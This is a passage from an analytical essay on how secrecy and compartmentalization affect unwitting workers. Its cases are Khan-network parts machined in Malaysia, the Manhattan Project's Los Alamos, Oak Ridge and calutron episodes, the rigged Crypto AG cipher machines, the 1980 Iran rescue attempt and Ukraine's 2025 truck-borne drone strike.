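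Tahir had sent somebody who could tell the staff what mattered about the parts, so they didn't have to work it out. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, became SCOPE's full-time technical consultant in April 2002. He imported and set up machines and recommended which metal to buy. The staff worked from his drawings. He took these back when a component was finished, and he erased the copies on the factory's computer. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets, and they accepted this.

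Unlike the tube workshop, SCOPE didn't have to telephone the buyer about a gap in a drawing. A machinist could presumably ask Tinner, who could say what to do without saying why. The factory also caught some errors itself. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces documents showing that SCOPE checked the aluminium it received. The supplier asked its own broker for a discount because about 20% of the tubes were poor, and SCOPE had sent 15 drawings showing the defects. The staff could find a bad tube just by comparing the metal with the order, but probably only Tinner could have known if a drawing itself was wrong.

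It is unclear how well the parts would have worked, because Italian authorities confiscated five containers of them from a ship bound for Libya in October 2003, before they could be used in a centrifuge. The order also covered only some of the components. According to the police, SCOPE didn't have the skill to make the rotating parts, which are vital to a centrifuge. So the case shows that supervision can replace knowledge of the purpose when machining simpler parts to a drawing, but it is little evidence about harder work.

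Relying on Tinner carried its own risk, because he could betray the project in ways the unwitting staff could not. He has said he falsified some of the components, and he also became a source for the CIA. The Institute for Science and International Security says some reports date this to 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003. It doubts that he was sabotaging anything in March 2002, when he was taking such care over the quality of the metal. If he did falsify parts later, the people machining them had no way to notice. A principal who puts a witting supervisor in the factory needs less from the workers, but must trust the supervisor with the secret.

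It is unclear whether the staff could have guessed what the parts were for. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge. The country's atomic licensing board replied that they "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components", and that nobody could determine their use without seeing much more of the assembly. The seized casings, molecular pumps and crash rings numbered 2,208 each, which suggests about 2,200 copies of one machine. But the quantities don't identify the machine, and an oil company might also order parts in matching sets.

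The police had reason to protect the company, which the prime minister's son controlled (The Washington Times, 2004), and they made a point of arguing in their report that SCOPE broke no law and that Europeans were mostly to blame. Any staff who did wonder about the vanishing drawings had good reason not to tell the police. American officials had less reason to protect the firm, and Dawn's *N-trading* quotes one of them, apparently John Bolton, as saying that "perfectly reputable companies" could make such parts without knowing where they were going. I think the staff were probably ignorant, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for Walter Somers's suspicion, which is supported by records from 1988.

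The police report also says that some suppliers in the wider network, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, probably knew that the components could be for centrifuges. Others didn't, partly because similar parts are used in oil drilling and water treatment. These suppliers could have received much the same specification and drawn different conclusions, because the long-standing ones knew who was asking.

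### Why suspicion often leads to no report

A worker who suspects that an order is harmful still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose that reporting would cause the worker a loss L, through lost business, trouble or embarrassment, and that the worker values preventing the harm at H. Let p be the chance that the order is harmful and q the chance that the report changes the outcome. The worker gains from reporting only if p × q × H is greater than L, which means p must be greater than L / (q × H).

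Take a worker who values preventing the harm at 50 times the burden of reporting it (again an invented figure). If a report is sure to work, the worker should make it once the chance of harm passes 2%, so the 9% chance suggested by the tight tolerance and costly alloy is enough. If a report has only a one in ten chance of changing anything, the threshold rises to 20%, and the worker should keep quiet at 9%. The model is crude, and people don't decide this way in practice, but it separates the burden of reporting, doubt, and the expectation that somebody else will act.

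The most obvious reason not to report is the harm it can do. A workshop that reports its customer will probably lose the customer, and if the chance of guilt is only 9%, it will usually have accused an innocent one. Reporting didn't keep Walter Somers out of trouble either. Miller told the House that he had offered the government, on the firm's behalf, to withdraw from the contract or to carry on so that the authorities could trace it. After the seizure, customs still arrested Mitchell, and the customs commissioners wanted to make a public example of the firm, according to The Independent. Paul Ashwell, a lorry driver whom the British government believed innocent, was detained in Greece on a charge of importing a gun.

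But the 1988 reports did eventually help Walter Somers. The Herald recounts that the government's barrister, Julian Bevan, advised customs that those early approaches made a jury unlikely to convict, and the prosecution withdrew the charges on 15 November 1990 (Hansard, 1992). So a firm that looks far enough ahead may decide that reporting is safer. But an employee who reports over a manager's head may lose their job, while the firm keeps the benefit of a clean record.

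Doubt keeps p low, and a worker who tries to resolve it will often ask the person with the strongest reason to be reassuring. SCOPE's staff were told about trade secrets, and James was told that the pipes were for a petrochemical plant. An honest customer might have given either answer, so the worker learns little from such a reply but gains a reason to stop asking.

Psychologists call the last obstacle diffusion of responsibility, in which each of several people who could act leaves it to the others. It lowers q in the formula, because a report adds nothing if somebody has already made it. The supergun case includes an unusually clear example involving a firm and a government. Lilley said that his department's licences depended on what exporters told it about the nature and use of their goods, and that it made physical checks only if exporters or customs asked. Ridley said that a company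 had to apply for a licence if it thought its product might have a military application. Walter Somers had gone to the department and learned that it didn't need one. The department was relying on the firm to know what it was making, while the firm could take the department's answer as clearance. By the time James asked, Mitchell could tell him that the authorities knew all about it.

James rang MI6 anyway, but as chairman of the parent company he was unusually well placed to do so, and he presumably didn't fear for his job as a foundryman might have. The people whose suspicions appear in these records are managers, an MP and a chairman. Some of the men who forged and machined the tubes may have had the same thought years earlier, but people who keep their suspicions to themselves leave no record of them, so we can't tell from these two cases how common such silence is.

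A worker can also refuse the job without giving a reason, which loses the order but accuses nobody. This protects the worker's conscience more than it obstructs the principal, who can take the drawing elsewhere or describe the job differently. Wright said that Sheffield Forgemasters had once turned down an Iraqi request to make a gun barrel. The firm did, however, accept the order for petrochemical tubes.

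## What did compartmentalization cost the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, hid its purpose from most of the people who worked on it. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives their share of the country's population as roughly a thousandth. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, many of them learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

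General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project from September 1942, wrote in his 1962 memoir *Now It Can Be Told* that each person should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. He defended this rule as good security, but he also claimed that it made the project more efficient because it kept people working on their own jobs instead of following their curiosity.

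The rule works only if somebody knows what each job requires, which is easy to work out for a bricklayer but much harder for a chemist handling a material that hardly anyone has handled before.

Strict compartmentalization predated Groves. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces it to June 1940, when the committee that had taken over uranium research adopted security rules like those of the armed services. Its leaders wanted to keep Germany in particular from learning about the work, speeding up its own research, or attempting sabotage, and they wanted any bomb to come as a surprise.

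Groves bent security rules when he thought the bomb required it. In June 1943 an army counterintelligence officer reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Groves had chosen to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway because he considered him essential. He would presumably have relaxed compartmentalization too if he had thought it was slowing the work. But he may not have been able to tell, because people could not report ideas that compartmentalization had kept them from having.

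Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one part of many. The best-known complaints about compartmentalization come from scientists, who had the most use for information from other compartments and later published accounts of working without it. Workers who lost nothing by the rule had no reason to write about it.

### The exception at Los Alamos

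Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists at Los Alamos talk freely to one another. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, gives the reasoning. The work needed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to solve problems together, and they couldn't anticipate many of those problems until well into the project. The bomb also had to be ready by the time the plants had made enough explosive material for it. Nobody could have specified each scientist's task in advance, and scientists with only part of the information couldn't have filled the gaps.

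In return for letting scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work with each other, the Army isolated the laboratory on a remote mesa in New Mexico. Planners hoped the distance would stop secrets from spreading through the scientists' friends and colleagues elsewhere. Staff left their letters unsealed so that censors could read them. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's associate director, still resigned within weeks of arriving in 1943, partly because of the restrictions on talking to the project's other sites.

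The exception applied only within Los Alamos, and it covered the scientists but not everyone who worked for them. Both of the physicist Richard Feynman's well-known stories about secrecy involve people it excluded. One is about soldiers at Los Alamos whom nobody had told anything, and the other is about a plant in Tennessee that depended on information held at Los Alamos.

### The punched-card group

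In April 1944 the laboratory received IBM punched-card machines designed for business accounting. It used them mainly to simulate implosion, the design in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. A deck of cards held the state of the simulated bomb at one instant. Operators ran the deck through about a dozen machine steps to calculate the state an instant later, then repeated the process. Most of the operators were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, which the Army had filled with technically skilled recruits.

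In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled that the computing group's first leader, Stanley Frankel, became so fascinated by the machines that he stopped supervising anyone. When Feynman took over, the group had finished three problems in nine months. He thought the real trouble was that the soldiers were punching numbers that meant nothing to them. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave the soldiers a lecture on what the laboratory was building. They began to work at night without supervision and to invent better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman attributed the improvement entirely to telling them what the work was.

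Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, counts far more problems finished by the laboratory's computing group in 1944 than Feynman did. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, says only that the group had been finishing less than one problem a month, which is compatible with Feynman's figure. Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues (1978), in *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s*, an older account from the laboratory itself, give a figure close to Feynman's.

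| Account | Earlier output | Later output |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months |
| Lazarus and colleagues | about 3 months for one problem | 9 problems in 3 months |
| Archer | less than 1 problem a month | 12 problems from April to July 1945 |
| Lewis | 8 problems by the end of 1944 | 17 problems in 1945 |

Feynman took over in January 1945, so his nine months are roughly April to December 1944. Lewis counts eight problems finished in that period instead of three, or about 0.9 a month. Archer's 12 in four months is three a month, so the group sped up a little more than threefold, not ninefold. The gain may have been only a little over twofold, because Feynman also remembered a colleague, Robert Christy, telling him shortly before the first bomb test that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month.

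The 1978 account doesn't independently corroborate Feynman's numbers, because it cites his 1975 lecture, given thirty years after the events. It also credits the improvement to "later methods", not to the soldiers learning the purpose of their work. Feynman's figure of three problems in nine months may be a garbled memory of the first problem, which took three months by Lewis's account. That is only a guess, and Archer says the first problem was finished by May 1944.

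Several other things changed at about the same time. In November 1944 the group started using new multipliers that could multiply three numbers in one pass. Two of them could also divide. Before that, operators divided by looking up a reciprocal in another deck of cards and multiplying by it. In January 1945 Feynman replaced Frankel, who reportedly got on badly with the soldiers. By the spring, the operators had a year of practice and were working toward a bomb test in July.

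The order of events may be weaker evidence for Feynman's explanation than it first seems. Archer says the lecture probably took place in March 1945, when the group finished no problems despite its new machines and new supervisor, and output rose only afterwards. However, Archer may have chosen March partly because output was so low, in which case the timing is not independent evidence. The count of finished problems also makes April look more productive relative to March, since any problem nearly done at the end of March counts towards April.

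The biggest single improvement was running several problems at once. A single deck left most of the machines idle as it went round, so the soldiers gave each problem its own colour of card and ran up to three decks at a time. This could explain a threefold gain by itself. It also explains why Templeton (2022) claims on the laboratory's website that Feynman cut each calculation from three months to less than three weeks. Feynman told Christy that each problem still took much longer than that, and that the group finished one every two or three weeks only because it ran them in parallel.

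Lewis and Archer both say the soldiers came up with parallel running after they learned the purpose of their work. If the lecture prompted the idea, the speedup from parallel running is part of the gain from knowing the purpose and should not be subtracted from it. But the soldiers could have noticed idle machines without knowing about the bomb. The lecture may have given them a reason to care, or it may have shown them that their new boss would listen to suggestions, which he could have shown them without revealing anything.

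Another of their inventions required the operators to understand more about how the calculation fitted together. When a machine made an error, they used to go back and repeat the work. Then they noticed that a mistake on one card affected only its neighbours in the next cycle, and their neighbours in the cycle after that. So they corrected the error by running about ten cards around it through quickly as a separate deck, while the full deck of fifty kept going round. Feynman's lecture also taught them what the numbers meant, for example that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy. A secretive supervisor could perhaps have explained how errors spread between cards without mentioning the bomb.

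The people who did the laboratory's calculations by hand on desk calculators are the nearest thing to a comparison group. Lewis says nobody told them what the calculations were for. But their work was much more varied than the soldiers', and nobody seems to have counted their output in a way that would allow a comparison.

The hand-computing group shows what it takes to get reliable work from people who can't judge the answer. Its supervisor, Mary Frankel, wrote out sheets with a row for every operation. A sheet for averaging two numbers, for example, had two rows telling the worker where to find the numbers, one for adding them and one for dividing by two. The group did its more important calculations twice, and supervisors checked the results partway through. These checks could catch slips in arithmetic but not a mistake in Frankel's sheets. In an interview published by the Atomic Heritage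 Foundation, someone who did such calculations remembered handling figures of ten and twelve digits and knowing only that the work was connected with the war and might end it quickly.

### Uranium solutions at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project was building plants to separate uranium 235, the rare form the bomb needed, from the common form. Senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people below them knew neither. Los Alamos had sent instructions for measuring how much uranium 235 a sample contained, but Feynman recalled that the Oak Ridge staff never got the measurements right. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army objected at first, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place.

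Segrè saw workers in the plant wheeling a tank of green water, a solution of uranium nitrate. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said they would, and he asked whether it would explode.

Enough uranium 235 in one place starts a chain reaction. Water lowers the amount needed because it slows down neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium atoms. A chain reaction in a tank would release a burst of radiation that could kill the people nearby, but it would not cause a nuclear explosion. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required but didn't know about the effect of water, so it had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much purified material at once. The danger came about because the people who ran the plant had never heard of slow neutrons, and none of the physicists who knew about them had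 seen the plant.

Oppenheimer sent Feynman to put this right. Feynman inspected the whole plant and found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. For example, Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. To fix the problem, the plant only had to keep the boxes apart and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

Before the meeting, a lieutenant gave Feynman the colonel's order to tell the staff what to do but not how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that it was impossible for them "to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works". He added, as Oppenheimer had instructed him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

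The staff might well have obeyed the rules without the explanation, but nobody tested this because they were given it. The better argument for explaining is that no list of rules would have covered everything. If a rule says only that boxes in a room must stand a certain distance apart, a worker can follow it and still put a second stack on the other side of the wall. Someone who knows that neutrons pass through walls will probably see that the two stacks are too close together.

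After the meeting, the Oak Ridge engineers set up groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the plant, but they still made mistakes. When they showed Feynman the new drawings some months later, he pointed at a symbol he didn't recognise and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, mainly to find out whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and discovered that he had found a real fault. Knowing the physics didn't make the site permanently safe either. In June 1958, long after its purpose was public, a uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

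The episode is good evidence that compartmentalization can hide a dangerous mistake from everyone, although we rely mostly on Feynman's account for how close the plant came to disaster. The staff had lacked some physics, which isn't quite the same as knowledge of the plant's purpose. But in wartime, a good engineer who learned why uranium 235 must not accumulate would have been able to infer a great deal about what it was for, so the colonel couldn't make the plant safe without giving away part of the secret.

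### Did it delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, who first thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had kept American scientists from realizing early on that they could separate enough uranium 235 for a bomb. He said the British, who shared information more freely, had worked this out.

Ord gives some support to this. For two years the Americans didn't consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb, the kind that would work, until the British told them about it. The British sent a report, but Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

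Briggs certainly kept information from the people who needed it, but it is less clear that he was applying a policy. Ord describes Briggs's committee as badly run and short of money, and a committee like that can lose a report even without security rules. These events also happened before Groves took charge, so they count against the compartmentalization of 1940 and 1941, not against his version. Szilard objected to keeping secrets from one's own colleagues, not to secrecy as such. In 1939 he had tried to persuade Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish their work on chain reactions.

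A better-documented delay concerns thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes using the difference in temperature between two surfaces. The physicist Philip Abelson developed the method for the Navy, which President Roosevelt had kept out of the bomb project. Oppenheimer didn't learn how far Abelson had got until the spring of 1944. The method couldn't produce uranium pure enough for a bomb, but Oppenheimer saw that it could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants, which would increase their output. He wrote to Groves in April, and by the summer Groves was having a plant built.

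Groves had known about Abelson's work since 1942, but secrecy had kept it from Oppenheimer, who saw how to use it. Secrecy may not have been the main cause of the delay, though. Ord attributes the delay to the planners treating the separation methods as rivals and realizing only late in the war that they could connect them in series. People who knew about all the other methods had missed this as well. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Groves similarly said that they had failed to consider thermal diffusion as one part of the whole process, and that he regretted it.

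Nobody knows how much this delayed the project. In his memoir Groves wrote that a bigger plant, started earlier, would have made an appreciable difference to the output of uranium 235 in June and July 1945. That suggests a delay of weeks, or perhaps a few months, in a project that took about three years.

### The calutron operators

The best-known story on Groves's side comes from the same site. One Oak Ridge plant separated uranium with calutrons, machines that bend a beam of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field so that the lighter ones land in a different place. This method took a quarter of the project's budget, by Ord's figures. The operators were mostly young women from the surrounding area. The contractor, Tennessee Eastman, trained them to turn knobs to keep the needles on their dials where they should be, and didn't tell them what the machines did.

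The claim that the calutron operators outproduced scientists comes from *The Road to Trinity*, the 1987 memoir of Kenneth Nichols, who managed the Manhattan District under Groves. Nichols told Ernest Lawrence, the calutron's inventor, that the young women were getting more out of the machines than Lawrence's own scientists. The two men agreed to a production race, and Lawrence lost. Nichols said this was because the scientists couldn't resist investigating every small fluctuation of the dials, while the operators just corrected it. The story is usually told without production figures, so it isn't possible to say how much the operators won by.

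Like Feynman's story, Nichols's was told decades later by somebody with a stake in it. The two groups he compares also differed in much more than what they knew about the purpose of the work. The operators had practised one routine task, which is a large part of why the purpose was easy to hide from them. The scientists were used to improving machines, and some of the fluctuations they stopped to investigate may have been worth understanding, which a short race wouldn't show. By Nichols's own account, curiosity about the machine slowed them down, not knowledge of the bomb. An operator who knew about the bomb and nothing about magnetic fields might have done as well as the others, or better.

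The story supports Groves's claim that some people work better when they keep to their own jobs, but it doesn't show that they had to be ignorant of the purpose of the work to do so.

### Leaks and spies

The official history of the project's security, declassified decades later, records more than 1,500 leaks of classified information to unauthorized people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also records about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and the National Counterintelligence Center attributes most of them to carelessness or ignorance.

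The 1,500 cases amount to about one for every 87 people employed at the peak. This rate is hard to interpret, because we don't know how many cases there would have been without compartmentalization, and the count also depends on how hard agents looked. Some alarms had little to do with the workers. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

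Compartmentalization mainly limits how much each leak can reveal, which a count of leaks doesn't measure. A calutron operator who talked too much could have revealed little beyond the dials. The project also hid its purpose better than its existence. A woman from the nearby town of Española, who later worked at Los Alamos, recalled that everyone in the area knew about the "secret" project but not what it was doing. A ticket clerk in Princeton had spent weeks watching crates leave for Albuquerque, and when Feynman asked for a ticket there, the clerk remarked that all that stuff must be for him.

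Secrecy itself could also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

Soviet spies learned a great deal about the project despite compartmentalization. The most damaging was probably Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on implosion at Los Alamos and delivered secrets in Santa Fe. Compartmentalization can't stop a spy whose job requires the secret, and Fuchs would have known much of what he passed on even under a strict version of Groves's rule. The free discussion at Los Alamos presumably gave him more. Oppenheimer's exception may have made the bomb come sooner, but it also let one person with access take a great deal at once.

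Hiding the project's purpose from a worker didn't necessarily stop him from becoming a spy. David Greenglass, a soldier and machinist at Los Alamos, testified in 1951 that he first learned what the laboratory was making from his wife, who had heard it from Julius Rosenberg. Rosenberg was recruiting Greenglass for the Soviet Union, and Greenglass later passed on sketches of parts he had worked on.

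### What money could buy back

The effect of compartmentalization on the Manhattan Project is hard to measure because there was no comparable project without it. Ord calls the atomic programmes of the five major powers something of a natural experiment, and the comparison with Britain is suggestive, since a smaller British effort understood the uranium bomb first. But the countries differed in too many other ways. The American government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its programme as in the three years before, and no other country came close. A difference that large would hide any effect of sharing information more freely.

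The money also makes the damage from compartmentalization harder to see within the American project. Groves paid for several ways of separating uranium at once, and for two types of bomb, because he couldn't tell which would work. The first bombs of each type were ready within three days of each other. A project that pays for every option can survive even if information often fails to reach the people who need it, because one part can fail or arrive late. The Manhattan Project's success shows that a principal with almost unlimited money and a mostly patriotic workforce could hide the purpose from most of its workers and still get very difficult work done. A principal who can afford only one attempt would have much less room for a mistake like the one at Oak Ridge.

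## What happens when intelligence services use people who do not know what they are doing?

When something went wrong at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project could send Feynman to look. An intelligence service often can't visit the people it uses, because they would then learn who they work for. Instead, it passes instructions through an intermediary, or cutout, and questions have to come back the same way.

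Suppose the buyer of the heat-exchanger tubes orders them through a trading agent. If the police question the foreman, he can lead them only to the agent, and if the agent has left the country they may get no further. An agent who knows what the tubes are for can answer some of the foreman's questions, but he has to be trusted with the secret, as Tinner was at the Malaysian factory. An agent who doesn't know is safer to use but can't tell which details matter. He might shorten "walls of 2 mm, no thinner" to "2 mm walls", and he might not tell the buyer when the foreman mentions a ridge inside the cut ends.

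These losses grow with each intermediary because the question has to pass through all of them on the way up, and the answer has to pass through them again on the way down. Suppose each intermediary passes on the important part of a message nine times out of ten (an invented figure). With one intermediary, the foreman gets a useful answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. With two it is 66%, and with three it is 53%. Each step also takes time, and a foreman who expects no answer may stop asking. A longer chain isn't always worse, though, because an intermediary who understands the subject can correct mistakes as well as add them.

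### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million, hiding their ownership through a Liechtenstein law firm and shares that carried no names. Miller (2020) based *The intelligence coup of the century* on an internal CIA history and a German one, and officials in both countries did not dispute the documents' authenticity.

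The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to everyone else. The weakened machines used encryption algorithms whose output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, to find the pattern. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved, and nearly all of the staff, more than 250 by the mid-1970s, did not.

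Most of them could do their jobs well without knowing. The exceptions were the engineers who turned the algorithms into working machines. The algorithms came from outside the company, and executives often let the engineers believe that the German conglomerate Siemens had supplied them. The cover story was easy to maintain because Siemens really was advising the company, in return for 5% of its sales.

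The specification at Crypto AG was complete, so the engineers had no gaps to fill. But it contained a deliberate weakness, and a good engineer who finds a weakness in a cipher machine assumes that somebody has made a mistake. When a principal hides the purpose of a task, the people doing it usually catch fewer errors. Crypto AG's engineers easily caught what they took to be errors, and correcting them hurt the principal.

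Peter Frutiger had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. He made several trips to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints, and apparently fixed the weaknesses there without permission. The NSA then found that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. In 1977 Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, who knew who really owned the company, fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll and quiet.

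The next year Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and her colleague Juerg Spoerndli tested the machines and concluded that they could break one model by comparing only 100 characters of scrambled text with the original. Later she designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it couldn't break. The factory had built it into 50 machines before executives noticed. The executives restored the rigged algorithm for the rest of the production run and sold the 50 secure machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

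A fuller specification would not have helped, because telling the engineers to leave the weaknesses alone would have revealed that the weaknesses were deliberate. Managers blocked the repairs without a proper explanation, which was nearly as revealing. Caflisch recalled that "not all questions appeared to be welcome".

Wagner eventually told a few of the engineers that the company wasn't entirely free to act as it wanted. They took this to mean that the German government was restricting it, and they seem to have calmed down. He had disclosed part of the secret to protect the rest, the CIA's role. In 1979 the agencies also recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician, as the company's scientific adviser. Every six weeks he met the American and German code-breakers, then brought their designs back to the engineers. He was a cutout who understood the work, so little of the detail can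 have been lost, and the engineers found it hard to argue with someone of his standing.

Unlike most principals, the agencies could also check the finished product without relying on anybody's report, because the NSA could try to read the messages. This is how they learned about Frutiger's repairs and that something was wrong in Nigeria, which had bought a large shipment of machines but was yielding no intelligence. Two years after the sale, a company representative went to investigate and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

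The most serious breach came from Hans Buehler, a salesman who had travelled to Iran for years without knowing that the equipment he sold was rigged. Iran arrested him in 1992, but he had no secret to confess. He was released after nine months, when Crypto AG paid $1 million that the BND had supplied. He came home suspecting that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did. Nobody had ever asked him to keep the secret, and he told Swiss journalists what he suspected. In 1994 he appeared in a Swiss television report together with Frutiger, whose identity the programme concealed.

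At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, although Iran soon resumed buying. The Germans sold their share to the CIA in 1993, partly because they feared exposure. The CIA carried on until 2018, and the full story came out only when somebody gave the two histories to journalists.

The operation was very successful as espionage. At times in the 1980s, the company's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign diplomatic traffic that the NSA decoded. These accounts come from the agencies, and Miller warns that they have the biases of the people who ran the operation. But Spoerndli and Caflisch, who both worked at the company for years with strong suspicions, told him much the same about the engineers from their side. Spoerndli sometimes told himself that it might be better if "the good guys in the United States" knew what dictators were doing, which he now calls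 a cheap excuse.

### The Iran hostage rescue

In April 1980 American forces tried to rescue the hostages Iranian militants had seized at the U.S. embassy in Tehran. The aircrews must have known the mission's purpose by the time they set off, so they weren't unwitting as Crypto AG's engineers were. But the planners strictly compartmentalized the plan, even within the force.

Eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier Nimitz for Desert One, a landing strip in the Iranian desert about 600 nautical miles away, where transport planes would refuel them. The plan required six working helicopters to go on from there. Only five were fit to continue, so the commanders called off the mission. As the force was preparing to leave, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died.

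Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway investigated the rescue mission, and the public version of their findings is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). They could interview anyone in the Defense Department, and they identified 23 issues, most of which involved secrecy.

The planners considered asking a few experienced outsiders to review the plan as it developed, but decided against it because more people would then know the secret. They reviewed their own work instead. The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, also skipped the staff review that such a plan would normally get. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody produced a final written plan before the mission.

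Outsiders might have asked about the warning that grounded the first helicopter. Two hours into the flight, its instruments indicated a possible crack in a rotor blade, and the crew landed and abandoned it, as normal procedure required. But no helicopter of that model had had a cracked blade spar in more than 38,000 flying hours. The Air Force let its own crews fly a similar model for up to five more hours after such a warning, as long as they kept their speed down. The investigators thought an established squadron with its own staff might have looked into the warning beforehand, since it had also come up in training.

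Secrecy also discouraged rehearsal. The units trained at separate sites around the United States, and the whole force never practised the final plan together. The last trial of the refuelling, ten days before the mission, used two transport planes and four helicopters, far fewer than landed at Desert One. Some helicopter pilots later said they hadn't recognised the people giving them orders at Desert One. The investigators thought that a full rehearsal would probably have exposed the confusion over command, but that fixing it would not have changed the outcome.

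Forecasters on the planning staff knew that clouds of suspended dust occurred in the Iranian desert, and the weather section of the plan included a table showing how often, by place and month. To preserve secrecy, the forecasters had no direct contact with the aircrews. An intelligence officer brought the pilots weather information on regular visits, and the pilots had no way to question the forecasters. The helicopter pilots said that nobody had warned them about the dust, and the transport crews didn't know about it either.

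The helicopters flew into two large clouds of dust and lost sight of one another. One pilot, whose instruments were failing, turned back when he was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One. The crew of the leading transport plane knew that the weather at Desert One was good, but the force was keeping radio silence, so the pilot did not find out. He said later that he would probably have continued if he had known, and his would have been the sixth working helicopter.

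Radio silence caused another problem. The pilots had agreed that hearing nothing meant all was well, so they couldn't tell when a message had failed to arrive. The leader landed in the dust and didn't know whether the others had flown on or gone back.

Better communication might not have saved the mission. The helicopters arrived up to 85 minutes late, and the investigators thought that continuing so late could have led to something worse. They also doubted that direct contact between pilots and forecasters would have changed what happened that night, though the crews would have been better prepared. One incident supports using intermediaries. The helicopter crews received a raw report about Iranian radar that contradicted the intelligence analysts' final conclusions, and it may have affected how high they flew.

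The investigators considered secrecy essential, and it worked, since Iran apparently learned nothing until the mission had failed. But they thought slightly looser rules inside the force would have improved its chances at a small extra risk, though they added that this was easier to see in hindsight. For example, they found that secrecy was the only obstacle to launching 11 helicopters instead of eight, and with 11 the mission could probably have continued despite three breakdowns. Each extra helicopter would also have increased the chance of someone noticing.

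William Odom, an officer on the National Security Council staff, read the full classified version. In *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, he told the president's national security adviser that secrecy had made most of the other ten major issues worse. But he thought the investigators had been too hard on some of the security measures, and he blamed much of the trouble on rivalry between the armed services. The Navy, for instance, never appointed a commander for its part of the force. Secrecy can be an excuse for not consulting people one already wanted to leave out, so it probably gets some of the blame for problems that would have happened without it.

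### The drone strike on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones. It had hidden them in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries, and the cabin roofs opened by remote control once the lorries were near the bases. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said afterwards that the drivers had not known what they were carrying, according to the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona (2025).

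The drivers also said they didn't know what they were part of. Militarnyi's *Truck Drivers Share Their Role in Operation Spider's Web* relays what several of them reportedly told Russian investigators. They had taken a job delivering frame houses for a man called Artem, who told them where to stop. One stopped near a petrol station by an air base in the Murmansk region and another near a café in Siberia, and then drones started flying out of their loads. A driver in Russian custody would say this whether or not it was true. The best evidence that at least one driver really didn't know is that his finding out nearly ended the operation.

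The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the incident in December 2025 from participants' accounts. According to Charter 97's *Polygraph, Legend And Escape* (2025), which relays the Journal's account, the roof of one cabin came loose on the road, and the driver found the drones and called his employer in a panic. The employer, Artem Timofeev, was a Ukrainian living in Russia who was coordinating the operation there, and he pretended to be as surprised as the driver.

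According to Nasha Niva, Timofeev called an SBU officer, who consulted the head of the service, Vasyl Maliuk. The officer passed back the answer that Timofeev should tell the driver these were hunting cabins and the drones were for tracking animals. RBC-Ukraine adds that the driver then sent a photograph of the roof back in place and drove on.

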